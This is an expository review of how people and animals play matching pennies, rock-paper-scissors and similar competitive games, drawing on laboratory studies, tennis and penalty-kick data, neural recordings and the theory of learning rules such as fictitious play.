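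Wins and losses also affect the next choice. Atsushi Kikumoto and Ulrich Mayr studied this in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, using a version of matching pennies with a "fox" as the matcher and a "rabbit" as the mismatcher. In each round, a circle appeared at the top or bottom of a frame, and the player chose to freeze it there or make it run to the other end. In most experiments, the opponent was a program that switched rules with a fixed probability, ranging from 20 to 80 percent, and did not react to the player.

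Against a program that switches 80 percent of the time, the best response after a win is to switch as well. After a loss, the best response is to repeat the same choice, because the program will probably switch to the one the player needs to win. Participants switched more often after wins when their opponent switched more often, but after losses they switched close to half the time whichever opponent they faced.

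Kikumoto and Mayr think this happens because players keep using their model of the opponent after a win, which suggests the model is working, but set it aside after a loss and choose without reference to the past. Players don't seem to do this for lack of time, since lengthening the pause between rounds from 0.3 seconds to one second made no difference. Recordings of brain activity fit this account, as signals after a win carried information about the opponent's switching, and most of that information faded after a loss. The pattern also appeared when people played each other, although people's switch rates varied much less than the programs' did.

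Participants also had a general tendency to repeat their last choice (perseveration) and a tendency towards win-stay, lose-shift. Perseveration was much weaker in an experiment that replaced the freeze and run rules with a plain choice between two positions, so part of it may come from the effort of changing rules.

Choosing at random after a loss is safe, but it makes no use of what the player has learned about the opponent. Against the 80 percent switcher, a player who switches 80 percent of the time after wins and chooses at random after losses would win about 61 percent of rounds, while a best response would win 80 percent. Participants did worse than this hypothetical player because they were reluctant to switch often enough after wins. Those who kept more of their opponent model after losses won more, against both human opponents and the programs.

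### Which patterns people can escape in rock-paper-scissors

Players can be predictable in more ways in rock-paper-scissors than in matching pennies. A player can repeat their own last move, shift "up" to the move that beats it, or shift "down" to the move it beats. They can also do any of these relative to the opponent's last move.

In 2014, Wang, Xu and Zhou reported an experiment in which 360 students played rock-paper-scissors in groups of six for 300 rounds, with new random pairings each round. The overall shares of the three moves stayed near one third, but the mix within a group tended to rotate from too much rock to too much paper to too much scissors and back to rock. Individual players tended to repeat a move after winning and change it after losing. The rotation averages out over a session, so the pooled data look like equilibrium play.

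Batzilis and colleagues analyzed a far larger sample, more than a million games from a Facebook application that showed players their opponents' past choices. Many people's play was consistent with equilibrium at least some of the time, but players also used their opponents' records, especially when the expected gain was larger. With experience, players became better at exploiting this information, which is different from moving closer to equilibrium.

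In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2020), Erik Brockbank and Ed Vul had pairs of people play each other for 300 rounds and found strong evidence that participants exploited patterns in their opponents' moves. It is hard to tell what each player has noticed when both are adapting, so in the 2021 experiment Brockbank and Vul replaced one player with a program. They assigned each of 192 students to play 300 rounds against one of eight bots and told the students nothing about their opponent. Every bot predicted the student's most likely next move and played the move that beats it. The bots differed only in the kind of pattern they tracked, and so in how many counts they had to keep.

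| What the bot used to predict the next move | Counts kept | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| How often the player repeats, shifts up or shifts down from their own last move | 3 | People |
| The same, relative to the bot's last move | 3 | People |
| The player's last move | 9 | Neither |
| The bot's last move | 9 | People |
| Whether the player won, lost or tied | 9 | Neither |
| The last moves of both players | 27 | Bot |
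| The player's last two moves | 27 | Bot |
| The player's last shift and its result | 27 | Bot |

Average margins ranged from roughly 50 wins in the students' favour to roughly 50 in the bot's favour. Against the simplest bots, 17 of 21 and 22 of 26 students finished ahead. Against the two most successful bots, only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 students drew or won.

A student can beat a simple bot because the bot's play is predictable. Suppose a player has shifted up 40 times, stayed 30 times and shifted down 30 times. The bot predicts another upward shift, so after the player plays rock, it predicts paper and plays scissors. The player wins by repeating rock, and can keep winning this way for ten rounds, until the counts for staying and shifting up are equal. Students who beat these bots must have learned to exploit a pattern like this, whether or not they could have explained it.

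The losses are surprising because choosing each move at random would have held any of the eight bots to a draw on average. People who lost to the complex bots had therefore neither found the pattern nor played randomly. Brockbank and Vul asked participants afterwards about their effort and attention and found no significant differences between the bots, so discouragement is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that limited memory caused the losses, but note that people could also have had difficulty combining several facts about the last round.

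At each level of complexity, students did better against bots that tracked how the students responded to the bot's moves than against bots that tracked how the students responded to their own earlier moves. Brockbank and Vul know of no theory that explains this. The bot that could exploit win-stay, lose-shift, the pattern researchers have studied most, gained almost nothing.

The experiment also tests estimates of exploitability from recorded games. Using their data on human pairs, Brockbank and Vul had calculated that an opponent who knew one of the eight patterns could finish about 40 to 90 wins ahead, depending on the pattern. These estimates ranked the patterns very well, with a correlation of 0.96 with the bots' actual margins. But they were far too high, because Brockbank and Vul had assumed that people would keep playing the same way while losing.

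### Tennis serves

Students in a laboratory play an unfamiliar game for small prizes, so economists have looked for people with more practice and more at stake. A tennis serve is close to a simultaneous game. In men's matches the ball takes about 0.45 seconds to reach its first bounce, so the receiver has to lean one way before knowing where it will go. In the standard model, the server chooses to serve to the left or right of the receiver, and the receiver chooses which side to favour.

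The two conditions that Palacios-Huerta tested on penalty kicks, equal win rates and independent choices, also apply to serves. If receivers lean left too often, serves to the right win more points, so unequal win rates suggest that the receiver is making a mistake and the server is missing an opportunity.

In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders used about 3,000 serves from ten famous men's tennis matches to test whether servers won equally often to each side and chose sides at random. Win rates to the two sides did not differ significantly, but players changed direction too often for their choices to be random. The win-rate result rests on little data. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) notes that the two win rates were at least five percentage points apart in 29 of the 40 comparisons, but only two of these gaps were statistically significant.

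In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) removed that objection with ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Their test has a random element, so they ran it many times and reported how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5 percent level. It never did so for men's first serves, but it did in 45 percent of runs for women's first serves and 16 percent for second serves. The same test rejected equality every time on the 5,250 decisions in O'Neill's experiment, so the professionals of both sexes were much closer to equilibrium than the students.

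Among women, the test did not come close to rejecting equal win rates when the receiver ranked above the median, but strongly rejected them when she ranked below it. Gauriot and colleagues think being badly placed may hurt a receiver more against the faster serves in men's tennis, which would give men a stronger reason to learn or would weed out those who don't.

The order of serves fit equilibrium play less well. Gauriot and colleagues found serial correlation among both men and women. It was stronger among women, and weaker among higher-ranked men. Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) had found none, which appeared to conflict with Walker and Wooders' results. Spiliopoulos calculates that with samples as small as theirs, two studies of the same behaviour would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

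His own data cover 143,743 serves by 391 men. Sixty-nine percent of the players changed direction too often, and on average a player's serves formed 5.6 percent more runs than independent choices would. This tendency was stronger among lower-ranked players, while players who had been ranked first or second in the world tended to repeat a direction too often.

Servers who repeat too often might be responding sensibly to receivers who are used to servers changing too often and so expect a change. Spiliopoulos finds the pattern consistent with this, but the best players didn't adjust it to their opponent's ranking, so if they were exploiting receivers' expectations, they were relying on a belief about opponents in general.

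A receiver could gain little from the usual error when facing a typical professional. On Spiliopoulos's averages for serves from the right-hand side of the court, a receiver who always guessed "right" would be correct 51.4 percent of the time, and one who also knew the direction of the previous serve could be correct about 52.6 percent of the time. Some players are much more predictable than average, but the typical professional's pattern is small enough that a receiver might never notice it during a match.

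Serial correlation in tennis serves may not be an error. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* that muscle memory can produce it in equilibrium. A server may be more accurate when aiming at the same spot as last time, and a receiver may be better at returning a ball that arrives in the same place. The last serve then changes the chances of winning the next point, so the equilibrium probabilities change as well.

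Yet Anderson and colleagues conclude that the best players do not play the equilibrium. Their model includes serves aimed at the receiver's body, which most earlier tests left out, and lets probabilities depend on the score and the last two first serves. For most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic, they reject the equilibrium requirement that every serve direction wins equally often in every situation.

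This can be true even when the overall win rates are equal. Suppose a serve to either side wins 70 percent of points if it repeats the previous direction and 60 percent if it doesn't. A server who chooses each side at random half the time wins 65 percent to each side, and the usual test detects no problem. A server who always repeated would win 70 percent, at least until the receiver noticed. The scoring system enlarges the difference, because winning a service game takes at least four points and a lead of two. Going from 65 to 70 percent of points raises the server's chance of winning the game from 83 to 90 percent.

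Anderson and colleagues estimate that the best response would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 percent. These estimates assume that the receiver keeps playing as before. The strategy always serves in the same direction in a given situation, so a receiver would eventually learn it, and Anderson and colleagues do not recommend it to players. They also calculated mixed strategies that are harder to detect and still produce significant gains. They attribute the missed opportunity to servers' wrong beliefs about which serves work, rather than to trouble acting on those beliefs.

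Pooling also hides differences between ordinary and important points. *Minimax Under Pressure* examines the ten men with the most aces per match from 2010 to 2015, and separates points by whether the server was close to losing the service game. The results looked like equilibrium when all points were pooled, but separating them showed that win rates differed between serve directions and that players used their best serves more often under pressure.

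In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe's serves from the left side of the court went down the middle, to Björn Borg's forehand, about half the time, which looks like good mixing. But at 30–40, one point from losing the service game, he served there only 20 percent of the time. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving across to his backhand side before McEnroe had hit the ball.

Saving the best serve for the most important points could still be rational if opponents get better at returning a serve the more they see it. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges that its results cannot rule this out. They do rule out the simpler model in which each point is a separate game with fixed chances. Earlier studies used that model when they reported that professionals play the equilibrium.

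### Penalty kicks and the return to the laboratory

Penalty kicks provide some of the best evidence for equilibrium theory. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose studied 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues and found the broad patterns that the theory predicts, such as kickers choosing the centre more often than goalkeepers do. Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 kicks and could reject the theory's prediction of equal scoring rates to the two sides for only 2 of 22 kickers, about as many as chance would produce.

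Penalties are an easier test of unpredictability than serves. A kicker may wait weeks between penalties and usually faces a different goalkeeper each time. Spiliopoulos suggests that long gaps help players choose independently of their previous choices, because the last kick is no longer fresh in their minds. The small number of kicks per player also makes a moderate bias hard to detect. Gauriot and colleagues point out that combining kicks against different goalkeepers mixes games with different equilibria.

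Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij then brought professional soccer players into the laboratory, in a study published in 2008. The professionals played O'Neill's game and a two-choice game modelled on penalties, and came very close to equilibrium both in how often they made each choice and in the order of their choices. In O'Neill's game, their pooled frequencies were 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 percent. If this result is right, skill at randomising carries over from penalty kicks to card games in the laboratory.

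Levitt and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with students, bridge players, poker professionals at the 2006 World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American professional soccer teams, nearly all of them current players. No group came close to doing so. In a game where both players should choose red two-thirds of the time, students chose it 61 percent of the time and poker players 56 percent, even though bluffing well in poker requires randomisation. In O'Neill's game, 63 percent of the soccer players in one role deviated from equilibrium by more than ten percentage points.

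Levitt and colleagues tested whether the professionals departed from equilibrium because they expected weak opponents and were trying to exploit them. They had some poker players face a computer, and told them that it would play correctly and take advantage of any mistakes. The computer began with equilibrium play and then gave growing weight to predictions based on up to three past rounds. The poker players still departed from equilibrium. This lowered their win rate only slightly, to 48.5 percent in O'Neill's game and 49.6 percent in the red-and-black game, where equilibrium play in both roles would average 50 percent.

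Other poker players faced a computer that chose all its cards equally often. In O'Neill's game they won 57.5 percent of rounds, where a best response would win 62.5 percent. In the red-and-black game they won only 50.9 percent, where a best response would win 75 percent. They exploited the computer's fixed bias in O'Neill's game but almost entirely missed a more profitable one in the red-and-black game.

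Levitt and colleagues think the professionals didn't recognise the situation. When they asked twelve of the soccer players whether the card game reminded them of any other game, none mentioned penalty kicks. Other differences between the two studies might also matter, since the American players had 75 rounds in each role instead of 200 in one, played against teammates and sat in a locker room. Wooders later argued that Palacios-Huerta and Volij's own data are inconsistent with equilibrium, which leaves little firm support for a general skill.

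Experts may play closer to equilibrium when a laboratory game resembles the one they know. In simplified poker, expert players bet and called at rates closer to equilibrium than students did, although many individual experts still departed from it.

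## How animals play against opponents that track their choices

Experimenters can't explain a game to an animal, so it has to learn any strategy from its rewards. But animals will play for much longer than people. O'Neill's students played 105 rounds. By Harré's counts, three rhesus monkeys each played between 74,000 and 116,000 rounds of matching pennies against computers that tracked their choices.

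### Monkeys under rising pressure

In *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004) report how monkeys' play changed as their computer opponent switched from choosing randomly (algorithm 0) to using only their past choices (algorithm 1), and then to using both their past choices and their rewards (algorithm 2). After each choice, a red ring showed the monkey which target the computer had picked. Soltani and colleagues give these results for monkeys C, E and F.

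| | Algorithm 0 | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand target chosen | 70.0%, 90.2%, 33.2% | 48.9%, 51.1%, 49.0% | 48.6%, 49.1%, 47.2% |
| Choices that fit win-stay, lose-shift | 66.7%, 50.8%, 57.2% | 64.6%, 73.1%, 63.3% | 54.8%, 53.5%, 56.5% |
| Rounds rewarded | 49.7%, 49.9%, 48.9% | 48.9%, 49.1%, 49.5% | 47.7%, 47.0%, 47.8% |

Against a random computer, every strategy wins half the time on average, so favouring one side did not reduce the monkeys' winnings. Monkey E ended up choosing only the right-hand target. When the monkeys played against Algorithm 1, which penalised side preferences, those preferences soon almost disappeared.

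All three monkeys came to use win-stay, lose-shift more often during the algorithm 1 stage. In Harré's analysis, by the end of this stage the last round gave nearly 1 bit of information about one monkey's next choice, almost completely determining it.

The habit also made the monkeys' choices harder for algorithm 1 to predict. It amounts to copying the opponent's last move, so when the computer chose at random, a monkey with this habit was in effect using the computer as a source of random choices. Harré points out that copying is also simpler to compute than win-stay, lose-shift, which requires an animal to combine its own last choice with the result, and the red ring showed the monkeys exactly what to copy.

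Algorithm 2 could detect the monkeys' win-stay, lose-shift habit, and they then used it much less, though still more than chance would produce. If the monkeys had not changed their play in response, an opponent that always bet on win-stay, lose-shift would have won 63 to 73 percent of rounds in the algorithm 1 stage and 53 to 57 percent in the algorithm 2 stage. The monkeys were therefore harder to exploit in the second stage, even though their reward rate fell slightly because the computer now checked for more patterns.

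Monkeys behaved similarly in a three-target version, described in *Learning and decision making in monkeys during a rock–paper–scissors game* (2005). When the computer ignored rewards, they tended to choose whatever would have beaten its previous move. They did this less when the computer took rewards into account.

The three-choice game can show whether a player learns from rewards it could have had, which matching pennies cannot. A player who loses with rock against paper, and learns only from its own rewards, has a reason to avoid rock but no reason to prefer scissors to paper. The monkeys preferred the move that would have won, which suggests that they also learned from hypothetical rewards. The model that best described their play combined learning from actual and hypothetical rewards.

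### How reward learning can create a side bias

Why would a monkey come to favour one side when both sides pay equally? Soltani and colleagues show that ordinary reward learning can produce this result. In their model, each target has a value, V, which represents how much reward the monkey expects from it. After every round, both values shrink to a fraction d of their previous size. The value of the chosen target then changes by Δ₁ if the monkey won and by Δ₂ if it lost. The probability of choosing the right-hand target depends on the difference between the values:

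P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_right − V_left))).

Let U be this difference in values, and let Δ = Δ₁ + Δ₂. Against a random computer, each target wins half the time, so on average

next U = dU + (P(right) − 0.5)Δ.

If Δ is positive, choosing a target raises its value on average, even though the choice loses as often as it wins. A monkey that happens to choose the right-hand target a few more times will value it more and choose it still more often. Forgetting counteracts this by shrinking old values. When the value difference U is small, P(right) exceeds one half by about U/4, so learning adds about ΔU/4 to U while forgetting removes (1 − d)U. An even split is therefore stable only if (1 − d)/Δ is at least 0.25.

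The fitted values for the three monkeys were 0.234, 0.100 and 0.228, all below the threshold. With these values, learning and forgetting balance when the monkeys choose their favourite side about 72, 99 and 75 percent of the time. They actually chose it 70, 90 and 67 percent of the time. Soltani and colleagues estimated the parameters from the monkeys' choices against the random computer, which weakens the agreement as evidence. It shows that learning could have produced the bias, but a monkey might also have preferred one side from the start.

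A learner therefore doesn't necessarily come to play the equilibrium strategy when its opponent plays it. Soltani and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people also departed from equilibrium against a computer that played it.

### Values and habits in mice

Wang and colleagues trained five mice to play against algorithm 2 by licking one of two spouts. Over 81 sessions, the mice averaged 2.87 out of 3 bits of entropy and won 44 percent of rounds. The analysis included only sessions after a mouse had won at least 40 percent of rounds in three consecutive sessions. Reaching that level took about eight weeks of training. The analysis also left out the ends of sessions, when mice often licked the same spout about 30 times before they stopped playing.

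The researchers compared five models of the mice's choices. The best one combined learned values with perseveration. Each side has an action value Q, which tracks reward, and a choice kernel K, which tracks how often the mouse has recently chosen that side. If r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the updates after each round are:

- **Chosen side:** Q becomes Q + α(r − Q), and K becomes K + α_K(1 − K).
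- **Other side:** Q becomes (1 − α)Q, and K becomes (1 − α_K)K.

The learning rates α and α_K determine how quickly the mouse updates each quantity, and therefore also how quickly it forgets. A softmax rule then turns the differences between the two sides into a probability:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(Q_left − Q_right) + β_K(K_left − K_right)])).

The weights β and β_K determine how strongly values and habits affect the choice. If both are zero, the mouse chooses at random.

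On average, β and β_K added up to 2.15, with about three-quarters of this total on the choice kernel. The kernel's learning rate was 0.22 times that of the values. Suppose a mouse with these weights starts with every Q and K at zero, and α is 0.5, so α_K is 0.11. After one rewarded left choice, it will choose left again with probability 0.61. After one unrewarded left choice, the probability is still 0.54, because the habit has grown slightly while the value stayed at zero. After five unrewarded left choices in a row, the probability is 0.67. An opponent could exploit this persistence without knowing about the mouse's rewards.

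Other mice chose much less randomly in a task without an opponent, in which one spout gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and the two rates sometimes swapped without warning. Their weights added up to 4.50, with only 29 percent of the total on the choice kernel. Even with the largest possible differences in values and habits, a mouse would pick its less favoured side about 10 percent of the time in matching pennies, compared with about 1 percent in the other task.

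Wang and colleagues also simulated players with different balances of habit and reward learning. Players that used mostly reward learning or a mixture of the two earned similar amounts in matching pennies, but players that relied only on habit earned much less. The mice's balance was close to the point where earnings began to fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mice may have accepted slightly less reward in return for less effort.

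The review *Competitive and cooperative games for probing the neural basis of social decision-making* (Wang and Kwan, 2023) compares mice with macaques that faced the same computer algorithm. Rewards from several rounds back still influenced the macaques, while the most recent reward had a stronger effect on the mice. Macaques with higher learning rates also used win-stay, lose-shift more, but mice showed no such relationship. The two species used different equipment, so the comparison doesn't isolate a difference in ability.

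### How a brain might produce variable choices

The softmax rule describes how variable an animal's choices are but doesn't explain where the variability comes from. Soltani and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 neurons in which two groups, one for each target, compete by suppressing each other until one wins. Neurons fire irregularly, so the group with the stronger input doesn't always win. When 52 percent of the adjustable connections to the right-hand group were in their strong state, compared with 48 percent for the left-hand group, the network chose right about 55 percent of the time. In general,

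P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c_right − c_left)/σ)),

where c is the share of a group's adjustable connections that are strong, and σ was 0.21 in this network. This is the softmax rule again, with the connections storing the values and σ measuring how random the choices are.

Soltani and colleagues then compared two learning rules for the network. Under one, a win strengthened the connections for the chosen target and a loss weakened them, while the connections for the other target stayed the same. This rule could not reproduce the monkeys' play against algorithm 1. The target the network had just chosen usually had the stronger connections, and these often remained stronger after one loss, so the network stayed after wins more reliably than it switched after losses. It therefore repeated its choices more than half the time, whereas monkey E relied heavily on win-stay, lose-shift without doing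 so.

The rule that worked changed both groups' connections in opposite directions. A win on the right strengthened the right-hand connections and weakened the left-hand ones, and a loss there did the reverse. The network therefore also learned about the target it hadn't chosen, as the monkeys seem to have done in rock-paper-scissors.

This network has no mechanism for deliberately balancing its choices. If it has a built-in preference for the right, algorithm 1 detects this and picks left more often. Choosing right then wins less often, and learning weakens the preference. In simulations, this feedback removed most of the bias. An animal may therefore choose the two sides almost equally often because its opponent punishes imbalance, without trying to be random.

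Soltani and colleagues added a slower form of learning to the network to explain why win-stay, lose-shift increased over many days. This slower learning adjusted the network's learning rates to increase its reward.

### Slow habits and quick corrections

In *Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game*, Liu, Miller and Seo (2024) studied monkeys that played against a computer that exploited patterns in their choices. They report that the effect of past choices faded slowly over several rounds, but that the last round had much less effect than this trend would suggest. Simple reward learning implies instead that the last round should affect the next choice more than earlier rounds do.

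To find out why, they trained a disentangled recurrent neural network to predict the choices of three monkeys. This type of network carries information from round to round, and its training penalises it for the information it keeps. It therefore ends up with a few separate quantities, each with an update rule simple enough for researchers to interpret. For one monkey, the network kept four:

- a slow-changing record of the monkey's own choices, which favoured the side it had chosen more often;
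- a slow-changing record of the computer's choices, which favoured the side that had been paying;
- a fast-changing record of how long the monkey had been repeating one side, which reset when it switched;
- a signal that pushed the monkey to switch after a run of repeats, especially if the last choice had lost.

The network predicted the monkeys' choices better than a standard reward-learning model with forgetting, and it came closer to reproducing the serial correlations in those choices when it played against the same computer algorithms. Liu and colleagues suggest that the slow habits let a monkey make thousands of choices with little effort, while the quick corrections hide the resulting patterns from the opponent. They have not yet tested this by manipulating the components separately. An opponent that knew when the corrections occurred could also exploit them by predicting a switch.

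A 2014 study by Hyojung Seo and colleagues provides evidence that monkeys adapt such corrections to their opponent. The monkeys played an asymmetric version of matching pennies against a computer for tokens they could exchange for juice. Their choices usually fit simple reward learning. But the monkeys departed from it after particular sequences of choices and outcomes that led the computer to exploit them, and they earned more as a result. The Kavli Foundation's *In a Battle Of Wits, an Area of Prefrontal Cortex* describes monkeys that usually repeated winning choices and switched after losing, but sometimes abandoned this habit when the computer was about to exploit it.

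Neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, carried information about these sequences. Monkeys with stronger switching signals there departed from simple reward learning more often. The monkeys therefore did more than follow their recent rewards, but they may not have had a model of the opponent. They could instead have learned that their usual choice tended to fail after certain sequences.

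*Prefrontal cortex and decision making in a mixed-strategy game* (Lee, Barraclough and Conroy, 2004) recorded neurons in monkeys playing matching pennies. *Neural correlates of economic game playing* (Krueger, Grafman and McCabe, 2008), a review of this and related work, reports that neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex helped encode the monkeys' choices. Recordings alone can't show whether an animal needs a brain area to play this way. Researchers tested that in rats by switching off the anterior cingulate cortex.

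### Rats that stop trying to predict

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats choose between two ports while a computer predicted each choice. A rat could win only by choosing the port the computer had not predicted. The study used three versions of this computer opponent. Competitor 1 was similar to algorithm 2. Competitor 2 made the same predictions but acted on any bias, however small. Competitor 3 used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

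In their first session against competitor 1, rats won 41.6 percent of rounds. The same sequences of choices would have won 34.4 percent against competitor 2 and 30.6 percent against competitor 3. But rats that faced the stronger competitors won about as often as those facing competitor 1, so they must have played less predictably.

After more sessions, some rats won up to 60 percent of rounds against competitor 1. Random play would average 50 percent, so these rats had found a way to exploit the computer, as Brockbank and Vul's students did with the simplest bots. Against competitor 3, rats won about 48 percent of rounds on average.

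To test whether rats facing competitor 3 were still learning from their rewards, Tervo and colleagues moved rats without warning to a task in which a particular three-choice pattern, such as left, left, right, always produced a reward. Random choices would earn a reward about 16 percent of the time, and repeating the pattern perfectly would earn one 33 percent of the time. By the third session, rats that had faced competitor 2 were earning rewards on 23.8 percent of choices. Rats that had faced competitor 3 earned them on only 14.5 percent, although both groups had produced the pattern by chance about equally often in the first session.

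These rats may have failed to find the hidden pattern because they were testing too many possible patterns. Tervo and colleagues checked this with simulated reward learners that tracked up to six past steps. The learners did as well as the rats against competitor 3 and as badly on the hidden pattern only when they received no feedback in the hidden-pattern task.

The researchers also injected a drug that temporarily shuts down the anterior cingulate cortex. Rats that had learned the hidden pattern fell back to roughly chance. Among rats facing competitor 2, the reward rate rose from 44.5 to 47.6 percent as their choices became more variable. Against competitor 3, the drug made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that the area holds a model of the task or opponent, which helps when there is a pattern to find but makes a rat easier to predict when the model is wrong.

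The switch between the two kinds of play seems to depend on the locus coeruleus, a small group of brain cells that supplies the anterior cingulate cortex with noradrenaline. Increasing this input prevented rats that had faced competitor 2 from learning the hidden pattern. Reducing the input allowed rats that had faced competitor 3 to learn the pattern, and they reached 22.2 percent by the third session. Increasing the input during play against competitor 2 raised the rats' reward rate from 41.4 to 48.3 percent.

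Tervo and colleagues intervened directly in the rats' brains, which gives stronger evidence about causes than recordings could, though most of these experiments used only four to six rats. They acknowledge that no experiment can prove that the rats' choices were random, and 48 percent was still significantly below 50. A later reanalysis, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, estimated how much computation it would take to generate the rats' sequences and found that the sequences' complexity eventually matched the competitor's.

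The rats' change of strategy made them hard to exploit, but it also made them miss easy rewards once a task with a simple pattern replaced the opponent. Equilibrium play has the same advantage and drawback.

### Pigeons, monkeys and chimpanzees with unequal payoffs

When payoffs are equal, an animal can reach the equilibrium frequencies just by correcting its side bias. Unequal payoffs are a stricter test, because each player's equilibrium frequencies then depend on the other player's payoffs.

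In *Pigeons (Columba livia) approach Nash equilibrium in experimental Matching Pennies competitions* (2009), two pairs of pigeons played games with varying payoffs, and visual signals showed which payoffs applied. The birds adjusted their choices to the payoffs and departed from optimal play in the ways people usually do, except that they tended to repeat earlier choices. A simple learning model often used for people described their play well, so pigeons need not reason about an opponent to play this way.

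Monkeys have also played the inspection game, in which a worker chooses to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to pay for an inspection. The cost of inspection affects the employer's payoff, but in equilibrium it changes how often the worker shirks. Krueger and colleagues report that monkeys and people in the worker's role behaved very similarly against the same computer opponent. Both followed the equilibrium prediction when inspections cost 0.5 or more, but shirked more often than predicted when inspections cost 0.4 or less. Wang and Kwan mention that the monkeys may have shirked too often because only shirking revealed whether the employer had inspected.

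Chimpanzees came closest to equilibrium frequencies. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had mother-and-child pairs play each other on touch panels for food. The matcher's payoffs changed across three games, but the mismatcher's did not. In equilibrium, the matcher should choose the right-hand option half the time in every game, while the mismatcher should choose it 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time. The matchers stayed close to half, and the mismatchers chose it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time.

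Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played the third of these games. Like the chimpanzees, they didn't know their opponents' payoffs at the start and couldn't talk to each other. The people's choice frequencies differed from equilibrium by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but they were also closer to equilibrium over their first 400 rounds, the number the people played.

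Martin and colleagues nevertheless predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than people's from the history of play. In the model they fitted, players estimate the opponent's next move from past moves, giving extra weight to recent ones, and favour the reply that should earn more. The chimpanzees also had higher learning rates than people. An opponent who knew this rule might have been able to exploit them, but nobody tested this, since the chimpanzees only played each other.

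Martin and colleagues think this responsiveness explains why the overall frequencies were so close to equilibrium. If the mismatcher chooses right too often, a responsive matcher soon chooses right more often too, which gives the mismatcher a reason to move back towards the equilibrium mix. Strong adjustment doesn't guarantee a return to that mix, because some pairs of learning rules produce cycles.

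They also suggest why chimpanzees might adjust more strongly. Young chimpanzees keep practising competitive play as they grow up, while human children turn towards cooperative play. Trained chimpanzees can also have excellent short-term memory for what they see. One named Ayumu could glance at nine numerals on a screen and, after white squares covered them, touch their locations in order with over 80 percent accuracy. According to the "cognitive tradeoff hypothesis", humans lost some abilities of this kind as they evolved, to make room for language.

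The experiment can't separate these explanations from differences in how the two species were tested. The chimpanzees were relatives and the people were strangers, although Martin and colleagues argue that kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive. The chimpanzees also had more practice with touch panels, which may explain why they responded in about 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.90 for people. Differences in motivation seem less likely to be the explanation, because the Japanese and Bossou groups played similarly even though the Bossou group had a strong financial incentive and the Japanese group had none.

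The evidence about learning is weaker than the evidence about choice frequencies. Martin and colleagues excluded a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions from the learning analysis because the animals strongly favoured one side of the screen, and even then the difference in learning rates was only moderately significant (p = 0.040). Choice frequencies averaged over all sessions stayed close to equilibrium, but opposite biases in different sessions can cancel out in an average, and an opponent could exploit a strong side preference while it lasted.

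## What happens when simple learning rules play each other

Two players who learn from experience may settle at the equilibrium, circle it or drift away from it, depending on how they learn. Theorists study this by letting two copies of a learning rule play each other. The table shows the outcome in matching pennies, where the equilibrium is for each player to choose heads half the time.

| Learning rule | Average play | Current policy |
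|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Approaches half heads | One certain move, repeated in ever longer runs |
| Replicator dynamics | Approaches half heads | Circles the equilibrium |
| Multiplicative weights, fixed step | Approaches half heads | Spirals outward |
| Softmax Q-learning, slow enough updates | Approaches half heads | Settles at half heads |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, small step | Approaches half heads | Settles at half heads |

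### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each player assumes that the opponent draws every move from the same mixed strategy, estimates that strategy from the opponent's past frequencies, and plays a best response to it. After t rounds, the update is

new frequencies = (t × old frequencies + latest move) / (t + 1).

Suppose both players of matching pennies start with heads and repeat their last move whenever the opponent's record is tied. The matcher then plays 3 heads, 10 tails, 18 heads and 26 tails, and each later run is 8 moves longer than the one before. The runs lengthen because a player switches only when the opponent's more frequent move changes, which takes longer as the record grows.

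Each run also becomes a smaller share of the record, so the frequencies of heads and tails approach one half. After 993 rounds the matcher has played heads 46.8 percent of the time but has switched between heads and tails only 15 times, so someone who always predicted a repeat would have been right 977 times out of 992.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' action frequencies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. The theorem holds for any starting beliefs and any way of breaking ties, as Moon states in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026). *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that her proof also limits how slow convergence can be. If the players have m and n actions, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m + n − 2)). Halving this bound takes 4 times as many rounds in matching pennies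 and 16 times as many in rock-paper-scissors.

When a game has many equilibria, the frequencies may approach the set of equilibria without settling on one. Moon gives an example based on matching pennies, in which Row wins 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Column also has a safe option that always loses 1/4. In equilibrium, Row can choose heads anywhere from 25 to 75 percent of the time. Moon proves that in games of this kind, a Row player who starts with no record never settles on one frequency, however the players break ties.

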